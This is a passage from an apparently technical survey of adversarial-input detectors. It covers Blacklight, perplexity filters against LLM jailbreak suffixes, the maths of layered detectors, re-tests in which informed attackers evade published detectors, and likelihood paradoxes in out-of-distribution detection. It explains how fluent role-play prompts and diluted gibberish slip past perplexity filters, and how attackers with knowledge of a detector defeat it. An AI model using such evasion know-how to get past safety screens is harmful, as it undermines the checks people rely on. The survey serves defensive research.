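
| Detector | TPR, CIFAR-10 | FPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR, ImageNet | FPR, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned on this kind of traffic | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Similarity and answer history | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

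Camera stills made up 29% of the harmless queries, so Blacklight's 31% false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 is consistent with it flagging nearly all of them and little else. A service that receives only holiday photos would see far fewer false alarms. The newer detector needs more queries before it reacts, about 20 on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. In a separate test, it flagged none of 100 runs of successive camera frames on either dataset. However, a scene that changes slowly, such as a street at dusk, might produce the same kind of drift as an attack.

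Attackers who know about stateful detectors can make their queries less alike, and some have got past Blacklight this way. These detectors also don't protect against someone who prepares an altered image on another network and sends it once, hoping it will fool the target too. For that case, Li and colleagues suggest combining Blacklight with adversarial training.

### Screening text by perplexity

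The best-known anomaly score for text prompts is perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a probability given the ones before it. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *P*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁))

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A filter rejects prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold.

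Researchers proposed this perplexity filter against automated attacks that append a string of tokens to a harmful request. A computer chooses the tokens for their effect on the model, without regard to meaning, so the string usually looks like gibberish. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites a finding that nearly 90% of the strings from one such attack have a perplexity above 1,000.

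A long, ordinary prompt can hide a short string of gibberish from a perplexity filter. If 90 tokens have a probability of 1/20 and 10 have a probability of 1/5,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 35. A filter can avoid this by scoring each window of 10 tokens separately, since the worst window here would score 5,000. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested both versions, and both caught every prompt that an automated attack had produced. A harmful request in plain English isn't the strange text that these filters are meant to catch, and both versions accepted all such requests in the test set because the researchers had set the threshold at the highest perplexity among them.

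Fluent attacks pass for the same reason. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 prompts written to elicit harmful answers through fiction, role-play and similar framings. They ran a windowed filter on these prompts at five thresholds for each of six open-weight models, and it flagged nothing in 3,000 results. Those results are weaker evidence than their number suggests because they come from the same 100 prompts, but a filter that caught even 5% of such prompts would almost certainly have flagged at least one.

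Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without a filter, so their own training protected them. Another model, Phi-4, complied with 24% of the prompts without a filter and 11% with one. If the filter flagged nothing, it can't have caused this drop, and smaller differences between defences in this audit may also be due to chance.

A perplexity filter takes little compute and stops one family of automated attacks, but it needs other protections alongside it. Tehabsim and colleagues found that it can raise frequent false alarms on real users' prompts, and any filter much weaker than the model it protects has theoretical limits.

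### What a second layer adds

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, and the system rejects an input if either one flags it. It is tempting to multiply and conclude that only 1% get through. This is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning that the second detector does no worse than usual on the attacks that the first one missed. In general, if the miss rates are *m*₁ and *m*₂ and the correlation between the misses is ρ, the share of attacks that both miss is

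*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, the share that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5% of attacks. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the share is 10% and the second detector adds nothing. Two perplexity filters would probably come close to that case, because both miss fluent text.

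Two unrelated detectors can have correlated misses because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose four-fifths of attacks are easy and each detector misses 2.5% of them, while one-fifth are hard and each detector misses 40% of them. Each detector then misses 10% of attacks overall. If their misses are independent within each group, both detectors miss 0.06% of the easy attacks and 16% of the hard ones. Together they miss 3.25% of all attacks, more than three times the 1% expected if their misses were independent across all attacks. An attacker who learns which kind is hard will send only that kind, and 16% of those attacks will get past both detectors.

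Designers can make detectors less likely to fail together by using different sources of information. Altering a camera image doesn't change the radar signal or the aircraft's position. Two detectors that use the same image are less independent, and an attack on one may also work on the other. Evtimov and colleagues recommend using models that check each other, but leave open whether one input can fool both.

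False alarms increase with each layer. If two detectors each have an FPR of 5% and their false alarms are independent, the combined FPR is 9.75%. In the earlier example of 100 attacks among a million inputs, the second detector would catch nine more attacks if misses were also independent, but would also raise about 47,500 more false alarms. Ideally, the two detectors would raise false alarms on the same inputs but miss different attacks. If the system instead rejected an input only when both detectors flagged it, the FPR would fall to 0.25%, but 19% of attacks would get through.

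The order of the checks and the effect of a rejection also matter. SMIRK brakes only if a detection passes every check (the radar, the network, the autoencoder and the rules), so each added check makes ghost braking rarer and missed pedestrians more common.

Layers are more valuable when the system limits the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, an attacker has a 41% chance of succeeding within five attempts. If each has a 1% chance, that falls to 5%. With unlimited attempts, the attacker eventually succeeds in both cases, but the work factor, measured in average attempts, rises from 10 to 100. These figures suggest combining detectors that check single inputs with one that tracks past queries to limit repeated attempts.

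### What official guidance asks for

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning lists three kinds of defence against evasion attacks that have held up: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves that no allowed change to an input alters the network's answer. Detectors are not among them. The taxonomy cites Carlini and Wagner's evasions and, like the sceptics, describes detection as difficult. For generative models, however, this voluntary guidance includes detection among the measures available after deployment.

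Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets binding requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run critical infrastructure. Where appropriate, these systems must have measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which can be achieved through backup or fail-safe plans.

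These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, but the amendments known as the digital omnibus postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, the amendments move the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Article 15 sets no minimum detection rate or limit on false alarms, so companies that build these systems will have to choose and defend their own figures.

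## How detectors fare against an attacker who knows about them

A second layer of protection helps most when an attacker can't defeat both layers with the same effort. Advocates and sceptics of screening disagree mainly about whether a detector meets this condition. Advocates argue that it does, because a detector may still flag an image that fools the network. Sceptics think it only adds a second condition to the attacker's existing search for such an image.

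### One search with two conditions

An attacker who has a network's weights can compute its gradient, which is how much each pixel affects the output. Most detectors' scores also change smoothly as the pixels change, so the detector's parameters give the attacker a second gradient, towards images that look more normal. In principle, the attacker then looks for a change δ that makes one combined quantity small:

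‖δ‖² + *c* × (network loss + detector loss)

Here the network loss is high while the network still labels the image correctly, and the detector loss is high while the detector rejects the image. The constant *c* balances these losses against the size of the change. When both losses reach zero, the network mislabels the image and the detector accepts it.

A simplified calculation gives an idea of what the second condition costs. Close to a given image, treat the network's output and the detector's score as linear, and let θ be the angle between their gradients. To shift the output by a fixed amount without moving the score, the attacker has to give up the part of the change that the detector would notice. The whole change must then be larger by a factor of

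1 / sin θ

At an angle of 60° the attacker needs a change 15% larger, and at 30° one twice as large. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and two unrelated directions in a space with that many dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle, so the attacker typically needs a change only about 0.02% larger.

This calculation weakens the case for making a detector as different as possible from the network it protects. The difference helps against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, but an attacker who has its parameters can avoid an unrelated detector most easily. The hardest detector to avoid is one whose score rises whenever the network is being pushed toward a wrong answer. Real scores are not linear, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it explains why adding a detector need not make the attack much harder.

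Some detectors include steps that aren't smooth, such as rounding colours, or steps that are random. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that neither kind protects reliably. An attacker can replace the rounding with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient, and can average the gradient over many runs if the steps are random.

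### Why a failed attack may prove little

If an attack on a detector fails, either no harmful change exists within the attacker's budget or the search missed one. The second is common, often because of gradient masking, which hides harmful changes from the search without removing them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference, all of which were reported to withstand attackers with full knowledge of them. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers got past six of these completely and one partly. The other two held up, and both used adversarial training.

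They also listed signs that a test was too weak:

- a single large step fools the defence more often than many small ones
- attackers without the network's weights do better than attackers with them
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images
- random guessing finds harmful changes that the gradient search missed
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate

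In each case, a more capable attacker does no better than a less capable one, or fails where success must be possible. For example, an attacker who can change the image without limit could replace the picture of the cat with a real picture of a dog.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examines a more recent defence, a classifier that combines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. Under the standard AutoAttack suite, the classifier kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The researchers first checked whether the designers' original attack worked. They rebuilt the network's last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have a slightly altered version that the network labelled differently, then ran the attack on it. The attack found such a version only 60% of the time, so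 its failures on the real defence were little evidence of robustness. With an attack suited to the defence, accuracy fell to 11%.

In the first version of the re-test report, a programming error allowed image changes ten times larger than the set limit. One of the defence's designers found the error, and Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images to disk and check them against the limit with a separate program. The corrected results come from only 100 test images, but the drop from 62% to 11% is far too large to be due to chance.

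### Ten detectors tested again

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner ran the best-known re-test of detectors. They took ten detection methods from seven recent papers and tried to evade each one at the three levels of knowledge described at the start (none, limited and full). They used their own CW attack instead of the weak attacks that many of the designers had used. The main measure was the average L2 size of the smallest change the attack found, with and without the detector. A good detector should make that change much larger.

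Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker made no attempt to evade them. Metzen and colleagues attached a detector network to a classifier's activations, and it caught 99% of images from simple attacks on CIFAR-10. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of images from the CW attack and rejected 28% of clean images. They found it hard to train, so a more skilful team might have done better, though probably not by enough to close the gap.

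Another detector checked the activations at several layers with a chain of simple classifiers and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. In the original evaluation, the first classifier caught 80% of attacks with no false alarms. In the re-test on MNIST, it caught 62% and rejected 37% of clean images, while the whole chain rejected 92% of clean images. A batch test based on maximum mean discrepancy could not distinguish 100 attacked digits from clean ones, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000 images.

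The most surprising result came from the density detector of Feinman and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the attacked images had a higher density than their originals, so the detector would have ranked them as more normal. Feinman and colleagues had seen the opposite on the same dataset with an iterative attack. Both measurements can be right, because the direction of the change depends on the attack, so lower density is not a general property of attacked images.

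The principal-component detector of Hendrycks and Gimpel had a similar problem. On MNIST, it relied on the blank borders around the digits. The last 74 of the 784 components consist mostly of these border pixels and carry less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training images. Ordinary attacks put faint grey in the border, which the detector flags, but an attacker who knows this can leave the border unchanged. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images on that dataset.

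### What full knowledge costs the attacker

None of the ten detectors withstood an attack that took them into account. The table lists the cases in which Carlini and Wagner reported how much the attacker had to change the input, measured by L2 distance.

| Detector | Images | Result when the attacker ignores it | Average change without it | Average change with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra output class for attacked images | MNIST | Caught 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
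| Separate network that reads the image | MNIST | Caught 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network that reads activations | CIFAR-10 | Caught 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density in the last hidden layer | MNIST | Worked, no rate given | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Variation under dropout | MNIST | Caught 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Variation under dropout | CIFAR-10 | Caught 95% | About 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Blurring before classification | MNIST | Undid 80% of attacks | 2.05 | No increase |

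The first two rows are the clearest evidence for the sceptics. These detectors caught nearly everything from an attacker who ignored them, but an attacker who took them into account could evade them with a change only 10% to 13% larger. In the third row the change grows by 34%, but it is still too small to see. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 distance of 0.227 alters each colour value by about one step in 256.

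The density and dropout detectors both increased the change an attacker had to make to an MNIST image by 80% or more. An L2 distance of 3.81 moves each pixel of a digit by about 14% of the range from black to white on average, and Carlini and Wagner judged that people would begin to notice a change of that size. They suggest that the density detector works on digits because it effectively compares an image with its nearest neighbours, which was already known to make MNIST harder to attack. The density detector gave no protection on CIFAR-10.

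Dropout was the only defence they did not consider completely broken. Because the network switches off different units on each run, an attacker has to find a change that works for nearly all the random versions. On CIFAR-10, the required change was about five times larger but still too small to see. They called randomisation the most promising direction for further work.

The dropout detector also shows how easily a tester can stop too early and honestly report that a detector withstands an informed attacker. The first attack that took the detector into account failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. The researchers found that, because of how they had combined the goals of fooling the network and evading the detector, the search could not balance the two. They then searched instead for images that many fixed copies of the network would give the same wrong label, and this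 attack succeeded 98% of the time.

Hendrycks and Gimpel, whose attack on their own detector mostly failed on CIFAR-10, may have been in that position.

Miller and colleagues could object that all this concerns an attacker who has the detector's parameters, and few real attackers have them. The strength of that objection depends on how well attacks built for one detector work against another.

### Does keeping the detector secret help?

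Carlini and Wagner tested whether images made to fool one detector would also fool a copy trained on different data. They split the training data in half, trained a copy of Metzen and colleagues' detector on each half, and gave the attacker the network and the first detector. On MNIST, 84% of the resulting images got past the second detector. When the attacker aimed for higher confidence in the wrong label, 98% did. This required a 28% larger change to the images, which people still could not see.

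Secrecy protected other detectors no better. An attacker with only 5% of the training data could build their own version of the density detector and beat the real one with changes of the same size as before. For dropout, 90% of the attacks on MNIST carried over to the real detector, and 15% more distortion raised that to 98%. An attacker working from a copy succeeded 98% of the time with or without the extra output class, and needed a change only 4% larger to beat that defence.

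By these numbers, if a designer stacked two detectors of the same type, each trained on its own data, an attack built against the first would also defeat the second at least 84% of the time. Separate training data evidently does little to make detectors of the same design fail on different images.

The 2017 experiments paired each detector only with a copy of itself, so it is less clear what happens when the designs differ. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) tested many combinations of deepfake detectors in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* These classifiers separate real photographs of people from generated or manipulated ones. That is a different job from that of the detectors discussed so far, but it raises the same question about secrecy. The researchers trained 60 detectors, varying the network design, the pretraining data and the kinds of fake in the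 training set. They altered 2,000 fake images with a budget of 8/255 so that one detector would classify them as real, then tested them on the others.

Attacks made against one detector usually failed against another. On average, images made with AutoAttack fooled the second detector 7% of the time, and images from a version of the CW attack fooled it 20% of the time. The rates were much higher when the two detectors were similar. A shared network design added 22 percentage points for AutoAttack. For the CW version, shared pretraining added 21 points and shared training data added 19. Many developers start from the same few public pretrained networks, so an attacker's detector may already share one of these features with the target.

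The average understates what a persistent attacker can do. Mamede and colleagues also counted how often at least one of the available images fooled the target. This happened 64% of the time when they excluded every source detector that shared the target's design or had been trained on all the target's kinds of fake, and 96% of the time without that restriction.

These are upper limits, because an attacker doesn't know in advance which image will work. Under the strict rule, the attacker has 60 to 80 altered versions of each fake to choose from, depending on the target. An attacker who can submit them one after another will often get through, unless the system limits repeated attempts. Many of the detectors were also rather weak, with an average AUROC of 75% on a mixture of fakes, and stronger ones might be harder to fool.

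Secrecy and variety help against an attacker who gets one try. But a detector still needs to be tested against an attacker with full knowledge of it, because an operator can rarely be sure how many tries an attacker will get or what the attacker has copied.

### Training the detector against informed attackers

The pattern continued after 2017. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) reduced the accuracy of classifiers protected by four newer detectors to 0%.

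Defenders can reasonably reply that most of the broken detectors had not been trained on attacks aimed at them, and that classifiers were just as easy to fool until researchers trained them on attacks. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) proposed a method called RADAR, which applies adversarial training to the detector and leaves the classifier unchanged. Each round of training generates images designed to fool the classifier and the detector together, then trains the detector to recognise them.

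The RADAR paper reports results for detectors before and after RADAR was applied. Before, for nearly every network tested, the detectors had an AUROC of 100% against attacks on the classifier alone and close to 0%, far worse than guessing, against attacks on both the classifier and the detector. After, the average AUROC against attacks on both was 98% or 99% on CIFAR-10, SVHN and a 50-class part of ImageNet. With the threshold set for an FPR of 5% and a perturbation budget of 16/255, most detectors let through almost no attacks.

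There are good reasons to doubt these numbers. Lapid and colleagues report that attacks generally succeeded less often as the budget grew, which is the last warning sign on the list above. Success on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet ranged from 0% to 17% across budgets, with the higher rates at smaller budgets. An attacker who may change each pixel by 16/255 may also change it by less, so the true success rate at 16/255 must be at least as high as at any smaller budget. The attack at 16/255 must therefore have missed changes that work. The detectors had trained on large changes, which would explain why small ones got past them, but the result for the larger budget is still unreliable.

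The search may also have been too coarse, since each step could move a pixel by 0.03, about half the budget. After RADAR, the attacker's loss stopped falling within a few steps. The researchers took this as a sign of robustness, although masked gradients would produce the same result.

Tramèr's theorem gives another reason for caution. One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers is 93.4% accurate, and its detector rejected 5% of clean images and let through almost no attacks at 16/255. If those results hold, the classifier and detector together have at least 88% robust accuracy at 16/255, and the theorem then implies that a slow classifier exists with 88% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best hardened network reaches about 75%.

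Training a detector against attacks may still be the right approach, but RADAR's results don't establish how much it helps, because the detector was trained and tested on the same family of attacks.

### A verifier that learns from attacks on itself

The detector that Vashagh and Razavi-Far presented in November 2026 uses the same idea, but its results are much more modest and so easier to believe. As described earlier, a second network, the verifier, checks the label from an ordinary classifier.

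The verifier starts as an exact copy of the classifier. The classifier then stays fixed while the verifier trains on images altered to cause trouble for both. Suppose the original *x* is a cat (*y* is "cat") and the chosen wrong label *r* is "dog". Within a budget of 8/255 for each pixel, the training procedure looks for an altered image *u* that makes this sum as small as possible:

*L*(*f*(*u*), *r*) − *L*(*g*(*u*), *y*) + 0.05 × *G*(*u*, *r*)

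Here *f* is the classifier, *g* is the verifier, and *L* is the usual loss, which is small when a network gives the stated label a high probability. The first term pushes the classifier towards "dog", and the second, because of its minus sign, pushes the verifier away from "cat". *G* measures how far the classifier's activations are from those of real dogs, so the last term pushes them closer. The researchers call the typical activations of a class its signature.

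Call the resulting image *x̃*. The verifier then adjusts its weights to reduce

*L*(*g*(*x*), *y*) + 1.5 × *L*(*g*(*x̃*), *y*) + 0.5 × KL(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*))

The verifier is trained to classify the clean image of a cat as a cat, classify the altered image as a cat, and keep its probabilities close to the classifier's on clean images. The loss term for altered images has the largest weight. Apart from the term that keeps the probabilities close and the choice of attack, this is adversarial training of an ordinary classifier.

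In use, the signatures play no part. If the classifier's label for an image is *ŷ*, the anomaly score is

*A*(*x*) = 1 − (the verifier's probability for *ŷ*)

and the system rejects the image if the score reaches a threshold τ for that label. The designer sets τ so that 5% of clean images with that label would be rejected. Suppose the classifier calls an altered cat "dog", and the verifier gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 20%. The score is 0.8, so a threshold of 0.75 would stop the image. But the attacker doesn't have to convince the verifier that the cat is a dog. Raising "dog" from 20% to just over 25% is enough, even if the verifier still considers "cat" far more likely.

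Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked the classifier and verifier together, with full knowledge of both. Among the attacks that fooled the classifier, the table gives the share that the system accepted. PGD is the kind of attack used in training, and APGD is a variant that adjusts its own step size. The third attack starts from AutoAttack's images and refines them against the verifier.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
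|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ budget of 8/255 | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| APGD, same budget | 57.5% | 56.8% | 51.2% |
| AutoAttack with refinement, same budget | 57.1% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| CW type, L2 budget of 3.0 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

The first three rows agree closely, which is encouraging because the verifier had trained on only one of those attacks. But all three attacks follow gradients towards the same goal within the same budget, so they are not independent tests.

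The last row is much worse for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and oddly better for STL-10. Image size probably explains most of this. If an attacker changes every number in a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255, the L2 distance is only about 1.7, so a budget of 3.0 allows larger changes than any the verifier was trained on. STL-10 images have nine times as many pixels. At their full size, the same change gives an L2 distance of 5.2, which makes 3.0 a fairly tight limit. The verifier's failure on CIFAR-10 may therefore be due as much to the size of the change as to the way of measuring it, and an attacker can choose both.

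The researchers also attacked four simpler detectors, using a separate attack designed against each detector's score. On CIFAR-10, the detectors accepted the following shares of attacks at the L∞ budget.

| Detector | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|
| Verifier | 57.2% |
| Weighted sum of activations | 98.0% |
| Energy, a score based on all the network's outputs | 99.3% |
| Highest class probability | 99.4% |
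| Distance to class averages, a simplified Mahalanobis score | 100% |

The verifier is clearly better, but the simpler detectors had no training against attacks on themselves. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed that training from the verifier, it accepted 99.8% of attacks, as bad as the others. So nearly all the benefit comes from adversarial training rather than from the second network. The signatures made detection worse. Without them, the verifier accepted 51.1% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 instead of 57.2%, although it was less accurate on clean images.

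The system compares less well with hardened classifiers. The attacks fooled the classifier on at least 96% of the images it had labelled correctly, and the system accepted 57% of these. Its robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 is therefore at most about 42%. Madry and colleagues' hardened network from 2018 gives the *right label* for 44% of images at the same budget, under stronger testing, and the best hardened network for about 75%. The verifier lets the operator keep an existing classifier and replace the detector separately, but the same kind of training still gives more protection against an informed attacker when it is used to harden the classifier.

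### Putting a detector behind a hardened network

An operator can also combine a detector with adversarial training. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) added a detector to adversarially trained classifiers and tested the combination with its own attack, which took the detector into account. On its own, the most robust of these classifiers correctly labelled 55.9% of attacked images. With the detector, the system correctly labelled or rejected 83.1% of them.

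If the two had failed independently, the figure would have been higher. The detector caught 73.0% of all attacked images, so we would expect

55.9% + 44.1% × 73.0% = 88.1%

The shortfall means the detector caught only about 62% of the images that fooled the classifier. A detector is needed only for those images, and they were harder for it to catch than the rest. With two much weaker classifiers, the combination instead did three to six points better than independence would predict. Perhaps the few attacks that still work on a well-hardened network are also the subtlest.

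A gain of 27 points would be a real obstacle to an attacker. But the designers ran the attack themselves, as Hendrycks and Gimpel once did, and given the history of such tests, the result should probably be treated as provisional until someone else has tried to defeat the detector.

### What would settle the question

To test a detector, outsiders first need a version they can run. Carlini and Wagner studied ten detectors and had to rebuild seven because they could not get the code, even after asking the designers. Released code does not always run, either. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) selected 211 papers that described a defence and linked to code for *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark of attacks. After a few hours' work on each, they could run the defences from only 46. The others failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. A useful release would also include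 the trained weights and the thresholds, because if a rebuilt detector fails, its designer can blame the rebuilding. The 2026 verifier's code is public, which helps.

The designers should also state the budget and the FPR at which they expect the detector to work. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the share of attacks caught at an FPR of 1%. On CIFAR-10, the verifier catches 21.5% of PGD attacks at that FPR and 38.8% at an FPR of 5%. Results at several budgets would reveal contradictions like the one in RADAR's figures. The attack's success rate should rise to 100% as the budget becomes unlimited.

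The verifier's CW results suggest that testing a detector with only one measure of change is not enough. A fair test would include L∞ and L2, with budgets that allow changes of similar overall size, and preferably L0 or patches as well. For each image, it would count the worst result across all these attacks, because a real attacker can use whichever works. To show that the detector adds protection of its own, the system with it should also do better than a hardened classifier alone under the same attacks.

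People other than the designers then have to keep testing the detector. Most detectors, unlike adversarial training, have been evaluated only once by their designers and perhaps once by someone else. Researchers have since found more than thirty published defences of all kinds to be ineffective.

AI agents may greatly reduce the work of repeated testing. In the later version of the benchmark, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) found that a group of agents could break 37% of the defences in real research code and 87% of simplified versions written as exercises. Those agents used models from 2025, and newer ones can probably do better. An agent's failure to break a defence doesn't prove that the defence is secure, so each run should include the check Zhang and colleagues used, in which the tester first shows that the same attack succeeds on a network known to be breakable.

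## Harmful inputs that look normal

An attacker who knows about a detector has to search for an altered input that passes it, but some harmful inputs pass without any search because they are ordinary by the detector's measure. An anomaly detector tests whether an input is typical of the training data, not whether the network will label it correctly.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose each input is a single number *x*. Half of all inputs are cats, whose values follow a bell curve with mean −2 and variance 1. The other half are dogs, with mean +2 and the same variance. The best possible classifier labels everything below 0 "cat" and everything above 0 "dog". The overall density of inputs is

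*p*(*x*) = ½φ(*x* + 2) + ½φ(*x* − 2)

where φ is the standard bell curve.

An attacker takes a cat at −0.5, which the classifier labels correctly, and moves it to +0.5, where the classifier labels it "dog" with 88% confidence. The density curve is symmetric around zero, so the density is 0.074 at both points, and a detector that scores inputs by density gives both the same score.

A stricter threshold hardly helps. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector rejects only values beyond ±3.64, where the classifier is almost never wrong. Even without an attacker, the classifier mislabels 2.3% of inputs, and the detector catches almost none of them. With real images, an attack can raise the density and so make the image look more normal, as Carlini and Wagner found for most attacked images on CIFAR-10.

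A detector can also measure how far *x* is from the average of the class that the network predicted. This doesn't help in the example, because the cat is 1.5 standard deviations from the cat average before the change and 1.5 from the dog average after it. A threshold strict enough to reject it at +0.5 would reject 12.7% of clean inputs, including the original cat at −0.5. No score based only on the value and the predicted class can separate an altered cat at +0.5 from a real dog at +0.5, because both are the same for the two inputs.

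Checking the input against the predicted class does help when the network's label doesn't fit the input. Suppose a flaw makes the network label everything around −1.4 "dog", and an attacker moves a cat from −1.5 to −1.4. The density there is high, so the first detector accepts the input. But −1.4 is 3.4 standard deviations from the dog average, and fewer than one real dog in 1,000 is that far out, so the second detector rejects it.

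Real networks seem to have many such flaws, which would help explain why the label-based detector by Wang and colleagues did much better than an earlier one that doesn't use the label.

### Confident errors on ordinary inputs

A simple safeguard against ordinary mistakes is to reject the classifier's low-confidence answers. In the example, rejecting answers below 95% confidence removes the values between −0.74 and +0.74. This rejects 10% of clean inputs and reduces wrong answers from 2.3% of inputs to 0.3%. An attacker can get past the rule by moving the cat to +1, where the confidence in "dog" is 98%.

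The confidence rule also fails on foreign inputs. It accepts a strange object at *x* = 10, which is labeled "dog" with nearly 100% confidence, and rejects an ordinary animal at 0, which gets 50%. The density detector correctly rejects the object but wrongly accepts the animal.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that real detectors confuse these questions too. Some flag an input as foreign when the network's answer is uncertain, and others do so when its activations are unusual. The researchers found that this causes errors that larger models, more data and training on sample foreign inputs do not remove.

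Dario and colleagues note that safety authorities such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency stress the need to monitor for foreign inputs, because networks usually do worse on them. But an operator mostly wants to avoid wrong answers, whatever kind of input causes them. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes judging a detector by how well it discards wrong predictions. In the paper's experiments, very good results at detecting foreign inputs could give a false impression of safety, and ranking detectors by those results did not identify the best at catching errors.

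The two standards conflict even on the training set. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that a classifier usually misclassifies some of its training images. These images are normal by definition, yet a safety monitor should reject them. A detector fitted to all the training images learns to treat the misclassified ones as normal, which may be why Guérin and colleagues got better detectors after removing them.

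Hardening a network is a more direct safeguard than anomaly detection against small, deliberate changes to ordinary inputs, but even the best hardened network mislabels about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images. A second network can also check the first one's labels, but this helps little if both learned the same mistake from the same data.

### Foreign images that score as more likely than the training data

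A density detector should at least be good at rejecting foreign images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that it can fail badly even at this. They mainly used Glow, a type of generative model called a normalizing flow. A flow *f* converts an image *x* into a list of numbers that should follow a standard bell curve, and computes the image's density from

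log *p*(*x*) = log *p*_z(*f*(*x*)) + log |det ∂*f*/∂*x*|

The first term is the density of the converted image. The second corrects for how much *f* stretches or squeezes the space around *x*.

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave images of house numbers from SVHN a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 photographs. In bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image, the SVHN images averaged 2.39 and the new photographs 3.46. Over the 3,072 values in an image, that gap means the model typically gives an SVHN image more than 10^990 times the probability density of a CIFAR-10 photograph. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. Two other types of generative model had the same problem.

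When Glow is trained on house numbers instead, it does not rate CIFAR-10 photographs as more likely than house numbers. The failure seems to occur when the foreign images are simpler than the training images, so reversing the score would just make the detector trained on house numbers fail instead.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) offers one of several proposed explanations, based on a known property of high-dimensional spaces. If an image consists of *d* independent numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest where all of them are 0, but random samples nearly always lie about √*d* from that point, or about 55 when *d* is 3,072. Samples almost never land near the centre because the region around it is so small, even though its density is far higher.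 Similarly, an all-black image had the highest density of any input tested on the clothing model, but the model never generated one.

Their remedy is to reject inputs that are too likely as well as those that are too unlikely. For a batch of *M* images, the test raises an alarm if

|−(1/*M*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₘ) − *H*| > ε

where *H* is the average of −log *p* over the training images and ε is here a threshold, set using clean images held back from training. The test detected the foreign images in several of the difficult cases, but the results for the same pair of collections varied drastically between generative models. It has to fail when the foreign images have the same likelihoods as normal ones.

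A second explanation uses entropy, which measures how varied a collection is. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on a formula from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. If *P* is the normal data, *Q* the foreign data and *p* the model, the average log-likelihood of *P* exceeds that of *Q* by

KL(*Q*, *p*) − KL(*P*, *p*) + *H*(*Q*) − *H*(*P*)

A good model makes the second term small. The first term is large if the model fits the foreign data badly, which helps detection. But if house numbers vary much less than photographs, *H*(*Q*) − *H*(*P*) is a large negative number and can outweigh the first term.

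Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain the problem in terms of volume. Probability is density times volume, so a region can have very high density but almost no probability if it is thin enough. For example, a three-dimensional model might draw nearly all its samples from a flat sheet of width 1 and thickness 10⁻⁷, and one in a million from a thread of length 1 and the same thickness. The thread would still be ten times as dense as the sheet. On this account, simple foreign images lie in thin, dense regions like the thread.

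The detector by Kamkari and colleagues therefore accepts an image only if its density is high and the region around it extends in enough directions. They compared it with two older ways of correcting the likelihood, one that adjusts for how well the image compresses and one that divides by the image's likelihood under a second model. All the AUROC figures below come from the same type of flow.

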